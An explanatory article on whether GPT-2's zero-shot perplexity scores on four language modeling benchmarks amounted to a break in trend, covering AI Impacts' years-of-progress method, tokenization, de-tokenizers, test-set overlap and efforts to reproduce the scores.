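# Was GPT-2 a break in trend? Its zero-shot language modeling scores measured in years of progress

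## GPT-2, perplexity and the question of a break in trend

GPT-2 is a language model, a system that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given what came before. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT, and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from the web. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 beat the best published scores on most of the standard tests of predicting text, without training on the text that came with those tests.

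Researchers had been improving scores on these tests for years, so new records were not unusual. Whether GPT-2 broke the trend depends on how fast the scores were already improving. One way to express the size of a jump is as the number of years it would have taken to make the same improvement at the earlier rate.

### The model and the claim

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper behind the announcement, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, covers four models of the same design, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1,542 million parameters. It uses the name GPT-2 only for the largest. All four are Transformers, neural networks in which each prediction can draw directly on every earlier position within a fixed span, here 1,024 tokens. A token is the unit a model predicts, which may be a word, part of a word or a character. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of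 50,257 tokens, so a common word is usually one token and a rare one splits into several.

The team wanted varied text of reasonable quality, but paying people to sift the whole web would have cost far too much, so it relied on the judgment of Reddit users. It collected the pages behind every outbound Reddit link that had earned at least three "karma", the site's points for approval. The resulting dataset, WebText, drew on about 45 million links, none later than December 2017, and contained slightly more than 8 million documents after the team removed duplicates and cleaned up the rest. The team also removed every Wikipedia page, because many benchmarks use Wikipedia and including it would have made the results hard to interpret. Even the largest model's predictions on held-out WebText pages were still improving with more training.

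Radford and colleagues' central claim was that GPT-2 achieved the best published result on seven of eight language modeling datasets. Those seven include the four considered here, Penn Treebank, WikiText-2, WikiText-103 and LAMBADA. The other three are the Children's Book Test, where a model picks a missing word from ten candidates, and enwik8 and text8, two bodies of Wikipedia text that researchers score by the byte or character. GPT-2 fell well short of the best published result on the eighth dataset, the One Billion Word Benchmark. Radford and colleagues thought this was likely because the benchmark has the most training text of the eight, which helps models that train on it, and because its makers shuffled the sentences, which removes any connections between them.

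OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), saying it would withhold the full model for fear of misuse and release only a much smaller version. In May 2019 it also released the 345-million-parameter model. Outsiders therefore could not run the full model on the benchmarks themselves for the first months.

### Perplexity

A good language model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. Multiply together the probabilities it gave to each successive word and the product is the probability it gave to the whole text. For a text of any length that product is vanishingly small, and it shrinks with every added word, so researchers take logarithms and average. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word. For a text of n words w₁, w₂, …, wₙ:

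perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [ ln p(w₁) + ln p(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁) ] )

Here p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability the model gave to the second word, given the first. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

If a model gives each word in a four-word text a probability of 1/4, the average negative log-probability is −ln(1/4), or 1.386, and the perplexity is the exponential of 1.386, which is 4. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to a choice among four equally likely words. If the model gave one of the four words a probability of 1/2 instead, the average would fall to 1.213 and the perplexity to 3.36. If it gave that word a probability of 1/64, the average would rise to 2.079 and the perplexity would double from 4 to 8. Perplexity rises sharply when a model gives the correct word a very low probability, and a single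 correct word with a probability of zero would make it infinite.

A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have a perplexity of 10,000. Penn Treebank has a vocabulary of that size. The best earlier published perplexity on it was 46.54, according to OpenAI's comparison, and GPT-2 scored 35.76.

Perplexity also depends on the unit it is averaged over. Suppose the model with the bad miss had split the same four words into six tokens and still given the whole text a probability of 1/4096. Its perplexity would be 8 averaged over the words but 4 averaged over the tokens, even though its predictions were no better. Two perplexities are comparable only if they are calculated on the same text and averaged over the same number of units, so Radford and colleagues used each benchmark's own unit, regardless of how GPT-2 split the text into tokens.

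### Three ways to meet a benchmark

A language modeling benchmark usually comes with training text, a smaller validation text for choosing settings, and a test text for computing the published score. A benchmark-trained model starts from scratch and learns only from the benchmark's training text. A fine-tuned model learns first from other text, then trains further on the benchmark's training text. OpenAI tested GPT-2 zero-shot, meaning without any training on the benchmark's training text.

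GPT-2's zero-shot scores reflect a disadvantage and an advantage relative to models trained on each benchmark. GPT-2 had no chance to learn a benchmark's subject matter or its sometimes peculiar conventions from examples. But it had far more text to learn English from, since WebText is thousands of times larger than the Penn Treebank training set, which has fewer than a million words. The balance between these two effects varies by benchmark. The choice of earlier models to compare with GPT-2 also affects any estimate of how far ahead it was.

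### What the four benchmarks contain

Penn Treebank is the oldest of the four. It contains newspaper prose from the *Wall Street Journal*, in a version that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues prepared for language modeling in 2010. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) criticized that preparation, which put all words in lower case, removed punctuation and replaced numbers with the letter N. It kept only the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced the rest, about one token in twenty, with a marker for "unknown". The result is unlike real writing and lacks the many rare words and names that a useful model has to handle. But everyone used the benchmark, which makes it very useful for measuring a trend.

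Merity and colleagues built WikiText as a replacement. They took Wikipedia articles that editors had rated Good or Featured and kept the capital letters, punctuation and numbers. They replaced only words that occurred fewer than three times, using an "unknown" marker. WikiText-103, named for its 103 million words, has all the articles they extracted. WikiText-2 has about a fiftieth as much training text. Both use the same 60 test articles, except that the marker replaces 2.6% of tokens in WikiText-2 and 0.4% in WikiText-103.

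LAMBADA is a different sort of test, in which the task is to predict only the last word of a passage. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) collects passages of about 75 tokens from unpublished novels. In one, a woman named Julia asks a man to take a photograph, telling him that she has already focused and he only needs to click the shutter. In the final sentence he throws his cigarette away and takes the "camera", which is the word to be predicted. Readers can guess it easily from the whole passage, but not from the final sentence alone.

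The researchers selected passages for this property. They first discarded any passage whose last word was fairly easy to predict, meaning that at least one of four simple language models gave it a probability of 0.00175 or more. For each passage left, two people in succession had to name the exact word after reading the whole passage, and then ten guesses from the last sentence alone had to fail. Roughly one passage in 25 remained.

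That filtering deliberately made LAMBADA hard for existing models. Paperno and colleagues tested an LSTM, then a standard type of neural network for language, and got a perplexity of 149 on unfiltered passages from the same novels and 5,357 on LAMBADA. LAMBADA perplexity covers only these hand-picked final words, so it can't be compared directly with a perplexity over every word of a newspaper or an encyclopedia.

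| Benchmark | Source | Training text | Test text | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | *Wall Street Journal* | 929,590 tokens | 82,431 tokens | 10,000 |
| WikiText-2 | Wikipedia | 2,088,628 tokens (600 articles) | 245,569 tokens (60 articles) | 33,278 |
| WikiText-103 | Wikipedia | 103,227,021 tokens (28,475 articles) | the same 60 articles | 267,735 |
| LAMBADA | unpublished novels | 203 million words (2,662 novels) | 5,153 passages | 60,000 in the first tests |

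### Why anyone counts in years

The day after the announcement, someone on an online forum about the future of AI asked how surprising GPT-2 was and whether it should change estimates of when advanced AI would arrive. One respondent saw little reason to expect much more within a year, but thought that a single new trick for deductive reasoning, combined with a lot of computing power, might now lead to rapid progress. Another advised against trusting demonstrations, since systems look better when their developers choose the inputs. That was a fair worry about the sample stories, which OpenAI acknowledged it had chosen by hand. It applies less to the benchmark scores because, as a commenter pointed out, nobody can cherry-pick a standard test if they report it honestly. The writer of an AI safety newsletter was surprised that a single tenfold increase in data and model size had been enough.

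All of them were comparing GPT-2 with their own sense of what was normal, and none put a number on the difference. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, already had a way to measure sudden progress in other technologies. Its long-running *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) set out to find cases in which a technology leapt ahead of its past trend. The group measures each leap, or discontinuity, by how many years early the progress arrived, so chess ratings, bridge spans and perplexities can be compared on one scale.

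AI Impacts took this up partly because researchers disagreed about whether AI would advance smoothly or in jumps. If progress is smooth, it makes sense to forecast it by extrapolating present trends. If it comes in jumps, shifts of power may be larger and warning shorter, and AI Impacts thought that research should then go into how to prepare. Its article *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found the arguments for expecting a large jump around AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board) unconvincing, but treated the question as open. It said that at least one substantial discontinuity in recent AI progress would shift this view, if it occurred on a measure that people had already been working to improve. Perplexity on Penn Treebank is clearly such a measure.

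When the group published its expanded findings in April 2020, over a year after GPT-2, only two of its roughly 38 trends concerned AI. Grace (2020) remarked in *Discontinuous progress in history* that two isn't very many. The two trends were the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, and neither contained a jump of ten years or more, the group's threshold for a substantial one. The group's trends did not include language modeling, so an estimate for GPT-2 has to start from the published benchmark records.

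Those records do not give a single number, because the pace of earlier progress and the amount of training text available to GPT-2's rivals both differed between benchmarks. The two WikiText benchmarks use the same test articles, but WikiText-103 has about fifty times as much training text as WikiText-2. GPT-2 trained on neither, and it had a much weaker record to beat on WikiText-2.

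## How years of progress are counted

The arithmetic behind AI Impacts' measure is short, but the answer depends heavily on which earlier progress the researcher uses and on what scale.

### The method

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* (2019) sets out the procedure. For a language modeling benchmark it has five steps:

1. Choose a metric, such as perplexity on the Penn Treebank test text.
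2. Build the record series, meaning the successive best scores and the date of each.
3. Fix the previous rate, which is the average yearly progress between two earlier records. One of them is the last record before the new result. The other may be the first in the series or a more recent one.
4. Divide the new gain by the previous rate. This gives the years of progress that the new result represents.
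5. Subtract the years that have passed since the last record.

In short:

discontinuity = (new gain ÷ previous rate) − years since the last record

In AI Impacts' example, progress has been running at 2 units a year, and the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new development reaches 800 units. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed since the last record, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

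Because of the final subtraction, a big step is not always a discontinuity. If a metric doesn't change for a century and then improves all at once by the amount expected over that century, the discontinuity is zero years. If a result comes later than the old trend predicted, the number is negative.

AI Impacts calculates the previous rate from only the first and last records of the earlier trend, rather than fitting a line through all the points. The figure is therefore easy to check, but it depends heavily on the choice of starting record, which is a matter of judgment. If a metric barely moved from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, the group might compare a 1992 result only with progress since 1967. After a single jump, though, it keeps the old rate for the next point and switches to a faster one only after two fast steps in a row.

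### Thresholds and exclusions

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and one of 100 years or more "large". It calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend. If the earlier points are few or scattered, it is not very surprising when the next one misses a line drawn through them. AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years and judged only 20 of them robust. It found discontinuities in 20 of its 38 trends, but it had picked trends that looked likely to contain them, so the share among ordinary trends is probably lower.

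The most important rule is that a point can be tested for a discontinuity only if at least two earlier records exist. A single earlier record gives a level but no rate of progress, so the second score published on a benchmark can't count as a discontinuity, however good it is.

The group also excludes a point if its value is too ambiguous or earlier data are probably missing. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each look more than a thousand years ahead of their time, probably because historians know little about earlier gins. Published benchmark scores are much better documented, but a record in an obscure paper is still easy to overlook.

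### AlexNet, the closest precedent

AI Impacts applied the method to AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. In this annual competition, which began in 2010, programs had to name what was shown in photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. A program made an error if the right label was not among its five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) lists the winning error rates as 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. The runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's.

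Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a turning point, and the vast majority of entrants used the same kind of network the next year. But in AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020) the jump comes out at only 3 years on the raw error rate, 4 on its logarithm and 6 on its inverse (1 divided by the error rate). The winning scores are enough to reproduce those figures:

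| Scale | Progress, 2010 to 2011 | Progress, 2011 to 2012 | Years of progress | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 2.9 years |
| Natural logarithm of error rate | 0.089 | 0.453 | 5.1 | 4.1 years |
| Inverse of error rate | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | 5.7 years |

AI Impacts thought the raw error rate was the least plausible of the three scales, because reducing an error rate from 50% to 49% is surely easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%. It couldn't use the data to choose between the other two, because two earlier competitions give only one year of progress, which fits any curve.

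The Toronto team also entered a version trained on ImageNet pictures from outside the competition's training set, and its error rate was 15.3%. Using that entry would raise the three figures to 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years. Whether to count results that used extra training data is a bigger problem for GPT-2, which trained on far more text than most competing models.

### Scale, window and floor

A made-up benchmark shows how much the choices matter. Suppose its record perplexity was 120 in year 0, 90 in year 2, 64 in year 4 and 60 in year 5, and a new model scores 40 in year 6.

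On the raw scale, perplexity fell by 60 points in the five years up to the last record, or 12 points a year. The new model cut it by another 20 points, which is 1.7 years of progress. One year had passed, so the discontinuity is 0.7 years. Other reasonable choices give much larger answers from the same scores:

| Scale | Long window (years 0 to 5) | Last-year window (years 4 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
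| Raw perplexity | 0.7 years | 4.0 years |
| Log scale | 1.9 years | 5.3 years |
| Log scale, after subtracting a floor of 20 | 2.8 years | 6.3 years |

On the raw perplexity scale, a fall from 120 to 100 counts the same as a fall from 40 to 20, although the second halves the perplexity. A raw trend also soon becomes impossible. At 12 points a year, the invented record would reach zero five years after it stood at 60, but perplexity can't go below 1. The log scale counts equal percentage cuts equally, and the logarithm of perplexity is the quantity that researchers train language models to reduce. On this scale, the invented record improved by ln(120/60) ÷ 5, or 0.139 a year. The new model improved it by ln(60/40), or 0.405, which is 2.9 years of progress at that rate and a discontinuity of 1.9 years.

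The assumed shape of a trend can matter even more than this. According to AI Impacts, the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which steepens toward a vertical line.

The number of years depends on the window used to calculate the earlier rate of progress. The invented benchmark had a slow final year, in which the record fell only from 64 to 60, so the new model looks far more impressive when measured against that year alone. After an unusually fast year, a short window would make it look less impressive. A short window reflects current methods and levels of effort, but its rate may rest on just two papers. A long window is steadier but can be badly out of date if progress has sped up. AI Impacts had the same problem with land speed records, which contain no ten-year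 discontinuities when compared with one straight line through the whole history, but four when the history is split into several lines.

**Floor.** Text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect predictor could not be certain of the next word, because a writer can often choose among several, so some perplexity would always remain. If that floor were 20, the new model's drop from 60 to 40 would have halved the distance still to go, from 40 to 20. To take account of this on the log scale, subtract the floor from every perplexity before taking logarithms. (On the raw scale the subtraction changes nothing, since the floor cancels out of every difference.)

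Nobody knows the floor for any of the four benchmarks, and the number of years depends heavily on it when a model's score is close to the floor. With a floor of 38, the invented result would be a discontinuity of 8.1 years using the long window and 13.4 years using the short one. Choosing a high enough floor could produce a ten-year discontinuity.

### Why ten years is a hard test for a young benchmark

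The ten-year threshold comes from a project about technologies with long histories. Its data on Royal Navy ships run from 1637 to 1876, and its main series of bridge spans starts in 1800. Ten years is a small part of such a trend, but researchers stop using many AI benchmarks less than ten years after their release.

The invented benchmark had five years of history when the last record was set, and the new result came a year later. With the long window, a ten-year discontinuity would require 11 years of progress, or 2.2 times everything achieved so far. Perplexity halved in those five years, so on the log scale it would have to fall by a further factor of 4.6, from 60 to about 13. On the raw scale it would have to fall by 132 points from 60, which is impossible.

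The same limit applied to AlexNet. At 2.4 points a year, a program that labeled every picture correctly in 2012 would have counted as only 9.75 years of progress on the raw error rate, so no result could have been a ten-year discontinuity on that scale. A ten-year discontinuity would have required an error rate of about 9.7% on the log scale, or 13.3% on the inverse scale. The finding that AlexNet was not a ten-year discontinuity is therefore weak evidence that progress in image recognition was smooth.

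The WikiText benchmarks were less than three years old when OpenAI announced GPT-2. With the long window, a ten-year discontinuity on them would require a jump more than three times as large as all earlier progress. A lead of two or three years would be remarkable on benchmarks that young, even though AI Impacts would not list it.

### Newer tests for breaks in AI trends

Since 2025, researchers have tested AI trend lines with more formal statistics. Most of these tests look for a change in the rate of progress, so they need data from both sides of the suspected break. AI Impacts' method assesses a single result using only the data that came before it.

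Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted two connected lines to its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 a year afterwards. Two lines can always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used measures of fit that penalize the extra flexibility, and two lines still scored better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper the index builds on, also located a break in April 2024. It estimated that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling it required to count a change as an acceleration.

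Whether these tests find a break can also depend on the scale used to measure progress. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts at directing machine learning experiments. It tested for a break at nearly every model's release date, then compared the best candidate with 3,000 simulated series that had no break. The computing power that systems needed to match the experts' scores showed a clear break in December 2025, but the systems' scores relative to the experts' did not.

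A positive result doesn't necessarily mean a sudden change, either. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that, given enough data, a standard test for a break in trend will also report one when the trend speeds up smoothly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addressed this by comparing how well eight curves, some smooth and some broken, predicted later data. Progress had accelerated on three of the four metrics, but several curves predicted the data about equally well. The fourth metric had only about a year of data from before the suspected change, too little for a strong test.

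Epoch AI's prediction intervals come closest to addressing AI Impacts' question. Each interval is a range around a trend line that should contain the next record-setting model nine times out of ten. OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, scored 142.7 on the index in December 2024. The trend for models without such training was rising by about 6 points a year and had a range of roughly 129 to 139 at that date. That put o1 well above the range and about 1.3 years ahead of the trend, which is far less than a ten-year discontinuity.

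### The calculation for GPT-2

The same calculation can be applied to each benchmark that has enough earlier records. Let P₀ be the perplexity at the start of the chosen window, P₁ the last record before GPT-2 and P₂ GPT-2's own score, with t₀, t₁ and t₂ as their dates in years. On the log scale:

previous rate = ln(P₀ ÷ P₁) ÷ (t₁ − t₀)

discontinuity = ln(P₁ ÷ P₂) ÷ previous rate − (t₂ − t₁)

On the raw scale, P₀ − P₁ and P₁ − P₂ replace the two logarithms. No floor is subtracted on either scale. The long window starts at the first neural-network record on the benchmark, and the last-year window covers only the year or so before GPT-2. Two scales and two windows give four answers for each benchmark. The log scale deserves more weight, for the reasons above. The gap between the two windows' answers is a rough guide to how settled the trend was.

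Each record's date is the day its first public version appeared, which for most papers is the day of the preprint. GPT-2's date is 14 February 2019. Conferences often publish a paper months after its preprint, and using the later date can change the answer on a short series. If the last record in the invented series had the date of a conference half a year after its preprint, the long-window answer on the log scale would rise from 1.9 years to 2.7. Missing a record can distort the answer as much. If another team had reached 50 in the middle of year 5, the correct answer would be 0.9 years.

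The rate measures progress per year, whatever researchers spent to achieve it, so the calculation makes no allowance for the computing power behind GPT-2.

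## How GPT-2 was scored on text it was not trained for

The calculation needs GPT-2's score on each benchmark and the last record before it. Radford and colleagues published both, along with the scores of the three smaller models. These are the perplexities:

| Benchmark | Previous best | 117M | 345M | 762M | 1,542M (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 46.54 | 65.85 | 47.33 | 40.31 | 35.76 |
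| WikiText-2 | 39.14 | 29.41 | 22.76 | 19.93 | 18.34 |
| WikiText-103 | 18.3 | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 |
| LAMBADA | 99.8 | 35.13 | 15.60 | 10.87 | 8.63 |

OpenAI took the earlier records from other teams' papers, which date from 2016 for LAMBADA, 2018 for Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, and January 2019 for WikiText-103. Even the smallest GPT-2 model beat the records on WikiText-2 and LAMBADA, but only the largest beat the record on WikiText-103.

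On the log scale, GPT-2 improved on the record by 0.046 for WikiText-103, 0.263 for Penn Treebank, 0.758 for WikiText-2 and 2.448 for LAMBADA. Any doubt about the scoring also applies to the years of progress. If its perplexity had been 5% higher, GPT-2 would not have set the record on WikiText-103, but its improvement on LAMBADA would have been almost the same.

### From tokens to words

To get a score per word, Radford and colleagues added up the log-probabilities that GPT-2 gave to all the tokens in a test text and divided the total by the benchmark's own word count. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) states the principle behind this conversion: the amount of information in a text, as a given model measures it, is the same however one cuts the text up. In terms of perplexity:

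words × ln(perplexity per word) = tokens × ln(perplexity per token)

A real example comes from a blog article, skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024), which runs the full GPT-2 on the prompt for OpenAI's best-known sample story. The prompt contains the phrase "a herd of unicorns". That is four words but five tokens, because GPT-2 splits "unicorns" in two:

| Token | a | herd | of | unic | orns |
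|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0828 | 0.000707 | 0.980 | 0.000373 | 0.9997 |

The five probabilities multiply to about 2.14 × 10⁻⁸, which has a negative natural logarithm of 17.66. Dividing that by the four words gives 4.41 and a perplexity of 82.7. Dividing it by the five tokens gives 3.53 and a perplexity of 34.2. The perplexity per token is lower only because "orns" is nearly certain after "unic", so it raises the token count by one but adds almost nothing to the 17.66.

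Most words are a single token, so the gap is smaller in ordinary text. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) counted about 1.1 GPT-2 tokens per word. At that ratio, GPT-2's perplexity of 17.48 per word on WikiText-103 equals about 13.5 per token. Comparing 13.5 with the record of 18.3 would give an improvement of 0.306 on the log scale instead of 0.046, and nearly seven times as many years of progress.

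Dividing by tokens also makes models hard to compare. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* found that the tokenizers of six recent model families split the same WikiText-2 text into 288,000 to 329,000 tokens. Dividing by bytes, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) does, avoids the problem, but the older records on these benchmarks are all per word.

### Odd formatting in the test text

GPT-2 was trained on ordinary web pages, and the benchmark texts are formatted differently. Penn Treebank has no punctuation, so GPT-2 wastes any probability it assigns to a comma there. A model trained on Penn Treebank avoids this loss because its training text has no commas. WikiText puts a space on either side of each punctuation mark and writes the hyphen in a compound word between two @ signs.

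The marker for "unknown" words is probably the worst of these obstacles. Radford and colleagues found it only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of WebText, but it appears roughly 4,000 times in the Penn Treebank test text alone, or one word in twenty. GPT-2 had to predict it like any other string. It could partly learn to do so from earlier appearances within its window of 1,024 tokens, whereas a model trained on the benchmark had already learned the marker in training.

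If GPT-2 gave the marker a probability of 1/1,000 each time and a benchmark-trained model gave it 1/20, that difference alone would raise GPT-2's perplexity on Penn Treebank by about 22%. These probabilities are invented, but they show that the marker's effect could be almost as large as GPT-2's whole lead on that benchmark. Later papers differ in how they handle the marker. *Any-Precision LLM* (2024), for example, splits it into five separate characters, because a tokenizer that treats it as a special token makes perplexity much worse. Penn Treebank scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even when the test text is nominally the same.

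OpenAI partly addressed the formatting problem with "de-tokenizers", rules that turn a benchmark's text back into something closer to normal writing. It did not release its evaluation code, but NVIDIA later published similar rules for WikiText, which Stanford NLP reuses. NVIDIA's rules remove the @ signs that WikiText puts around hyphens and around the commas and decimal points inside numbers, and they delete stray spaces. For example, WikiText writes 1,500 as three units (1, @,@ and 500). The rules restore it to 1,500 before GPT-2 processes it, but it still counts as three words in the scoring.

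The rules have to be reversible, because if two originals turned into the same cleaned text, its probability would cover both and the score would be too good. Reversibility also limits what the rules can do. No rule can restore Penn Treebank's missing commas, because the benchmark doesn't record where they were.

Radford and colleagues report that the de-tokenizers improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, but they don't break this down by benchmark. Without the de-tokenizers, GPT-2 would have scored between 38.3 and 40.8 on Penn Treebank and between 20.8 and 23.3 on WikiText-2, and both would still have been records. On WikiText-103 it would have scored between 20.0 and 22.5, worse than the existing record of 18.3, so it probably set a record there only because of the de-tokenizers.

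### Is it still zero-shot?

Radford and colleagues describe the de-tokenizers as "a simple form of domain adaptation". The case for still calling the scores zero-shot is that GPT-2's weights did not change for the tests, and the team chose each model's learning rate using held-out WebText pages rather than any of the benchmarks. The de-tokenizers' rules about spaces and hyphens also contain no information about the subject matter of Wikipedia or the *Wall Street Journal*.

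On the other hand, somebody had to study each benchmark's formatting in order to write the rules. A benchmark-trained model has to learn the same conventions from examples, and learning them from examples is exactly what a zero-shot model is supposed to do without. The scores do count as zero-shot in OpenAI's sense, but they are not the scores of a model meeting unfamiliar text with no help, and on WikiText-103 that distinction matters a good deal. (For LAMBADA, OpenAI also filtered out common words that rarely end a passage, which raised the accuracy score.)

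### Test text in the training data

A model that had already seen the test text could score well from memory. Radford and colleagues removed Wikipedia from WebText as a precaution, but other websites quote and copy both Wikipedia and newspaper articles. The team therefore checked how much of each test text also appeared in WebText.

They reduced all the text to lower-case letters and digits with single spaces, then stored every run of eight consecutive words from WebText in Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a compact way to store a very large set, at the price of an occasional false match. Here the rate of false matches was at most one in 100 million, and when the team tried a million made-up strings, none of them matched. The team then looked up every eight-word run in each test text. For comparison, it did the same with each benchmark's own training text:

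| Share of eight-word runs in the test text that also appear in... | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the benchmark's own training text | 2.67% | 0.66% | 9.09% |
| WebText | 0.88% | 1.63% | 2.42% |

Many of the matches were common phrases, but some were longer duplicated passages. The WikiText-103 test set overlaps unusually heavily with its own training set, partly because one of the 60 test articles appears in both. Wikipedia editors also reuse paragraphs across articles, such as those on battles of the Korean War. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 share their test articles but overlap with WebText to different degrees, probably because WikiText-2 has more "unknown" markers, which break up runs of words that would otherwise match.

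Radford and colleagues concluded that overlap gave "a small but consistent benefit". They recalculated the score without overlapping examples for LAMBADA, where perplexity rose only from 8.6 to 8.7, but not for the other three benchmarks. In a rough worst case, if GPT-2 had memorized every matching run and predicted its last word with certainty, leaving those words out would raise its perplexity to about 36.9 on Penn Treebank, 19.2 on WikiText-2 and 18.8 on WikiText-103.

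The last of these is above the record of 18.3. But the record holder trained on WikiText-103's own training text, which overlaps with the test text nearly four times as much as WebText does, so correcting both models' scores in the same way would favor GPT-2. WebText has the larger overlap only on WikiText-2, where GPT-2's lead is far too large for 1.63% of the text to explain. Overlap is therefore not a good reason to shorten the estimate in years.

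OpenAI could repeat only part of this evaluation for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, omits the four Wikipedia-based tests because GPT-3's training data contained them entirely. It keeps Penn Treebank, which predates the modern internet.

### Attempts to reproduce the scores

Outsiders have tried to reproduce OpenAI's scores since the models became public, but without the evaluation code they had to guess the settings. *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a tutorial from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, tests the 762-million-parameter model on WikiText-2. The skeptric article covers the full model on LAMBADA and on enwik8, where scores are in bits per byte (lower is better). Lightrun's *Perplexity number of wikitext-103 on gpt-2 don't match the paper* records a discussion among programmers, one of whom had tested the smallest model. *Reproducing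 GPT2 125M* (2025) describes testing that model with an open-source program from the research group EleutherAI.

| Model | Test | Settings | Outside score | OpenAI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 762M | WikiText-2 | separate blocks, per token | 19.44 | 19.93 |
| 762M | WikiText-2 | half-overlapping blocks, per token | 16.44 | 19.93 |
| 117M | WikiText-103 | per word | 48.4 | 37.50 |
| 117M | WikiText | context cut to 512 tokens | 42.5 | 29.41 (WikiText-2) or 37.50 (WikiText-103) |
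| 1,542M | LAMBADA | lower-case passages | 16.0 | 8.63 |
| 1,542M | enwik8 | at least 768 tokens of context | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The WikiText test text has roughly 270,000 tokens, far more than fit in GPT-2's context window. The simplest approach is to split the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, as *The Pile* (2021) did to score GPT-2. But the model then has almost no preceding text to use at the start of each block. On enwik8, skeptric measured an average loss (negative log-probability per token) of 6.65 after one token of context, 3.39 after twenty and 2.31 after 1,024.

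Alternatively, one can slide the window in smaller steps, called strides, and score only the new tokens each time. With a stride of 512, every token after the first block has at least 512 tokens of context. Changing only the stride lowered Hugging Face's figure from 19.44 to 16.44. Many of the earlier records came from recurrent networks, which carry a memory of the whole text so far and don't lose context at the start of each block. A sliding window is therefore arguably the fairer way to compare GPT-2 with them. Radford and colleagues do not state which stride they used.

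Hugging Face describes its score of 19.44 as about the same as OpenAI's 19.93, but the agreement is a coincidence. As skeptric points out, Hugging Face averaged over GPT-2's tokens rather than words. At 1.1 tokens per word, 19.44 becomes about 26, and Hugging Face's other score, 16.44, becomes about 22. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because Hugging Face did not use de-tokenizers, and stray spaces and @ signs add tokens. OpenAI's score was therefore better than both of Hugging Face's, and a sliding window with de-tokenizers could explain much of the difference.

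Averaging can go wrong in other ways. Another user in the Lightrun discussion got perplexities of 23.85 on WikiText-2 and 28.19 on WikiText-103 with the smallest model, both well below OpenAI's figures. The script apparently kept a running average in which the latest batch of text had 30% of the weight, so the result depended mostly on the end of the test. In *Results on Wikitext-2 with GPT2 don't match paper*, brucardoso2 fed WikiText-2 to a different Hugging Face tool one line at a time and got 546.62. That tool averages the perplexities of the lines, so a short heading with no context counts as much as a long paragraph.

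The programmer who got 48.4 followed advice from Alec Radford, the paper's first author, to divide by the original word count, but did not mention using any de-tokenizers on the text. On LAMBADA, skeptric used lowercase passages with split punctuation, while OpenAI used the unprocessed novels.

None of these attempts shows that OpenAI's scores were wrong. Most differ from OpenAI's method in some known way, and those differences mostly shift the results in the direction that would explain the mismatch. But the published scores contain one oddity. Because GPT-2 trained on neither WikiText dataset, the two tests differ for it only in how often the "unknown" marker replaces a word. The three smaller models did worse on WikiText-103 than on WikiText-2, by 28%, 16% and 11% from smallest to largest, while the full model did 5% better.

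The gap may really shrink as models grow, because WikiText-103 keeps more of the rare names and larger models are better at predicting them. Or OpenAI may have scored the full model on WikiText-103 with more favorable settings, such as a shorter stride. If the gap had stayed at 11%, the full model would have scored about 20.3 and missed the record.

### What could change the number of years

On the log scale, a scoring choice that raises perplexity by a given percentage takes the same amount off the improvement on every benchmark. Hugging Face's change of stride, converted to words, was worth about 20%, or 0.18 on the log scale. The table compares GPT-2's published improvement with what would remain if its perplexity had been 20% higher, or if OpenAI had not used de-tokenizers:

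| Benchmark | As published | Perplexity 20% higher | No de-tokenizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.263 | 0.081 | 0.133 to 0.196 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.758 | 0.576 | 0.517 to 0.630 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.046 | no record | no record |
| LAMBADA | 2.448 | 2.266 | not applicable |

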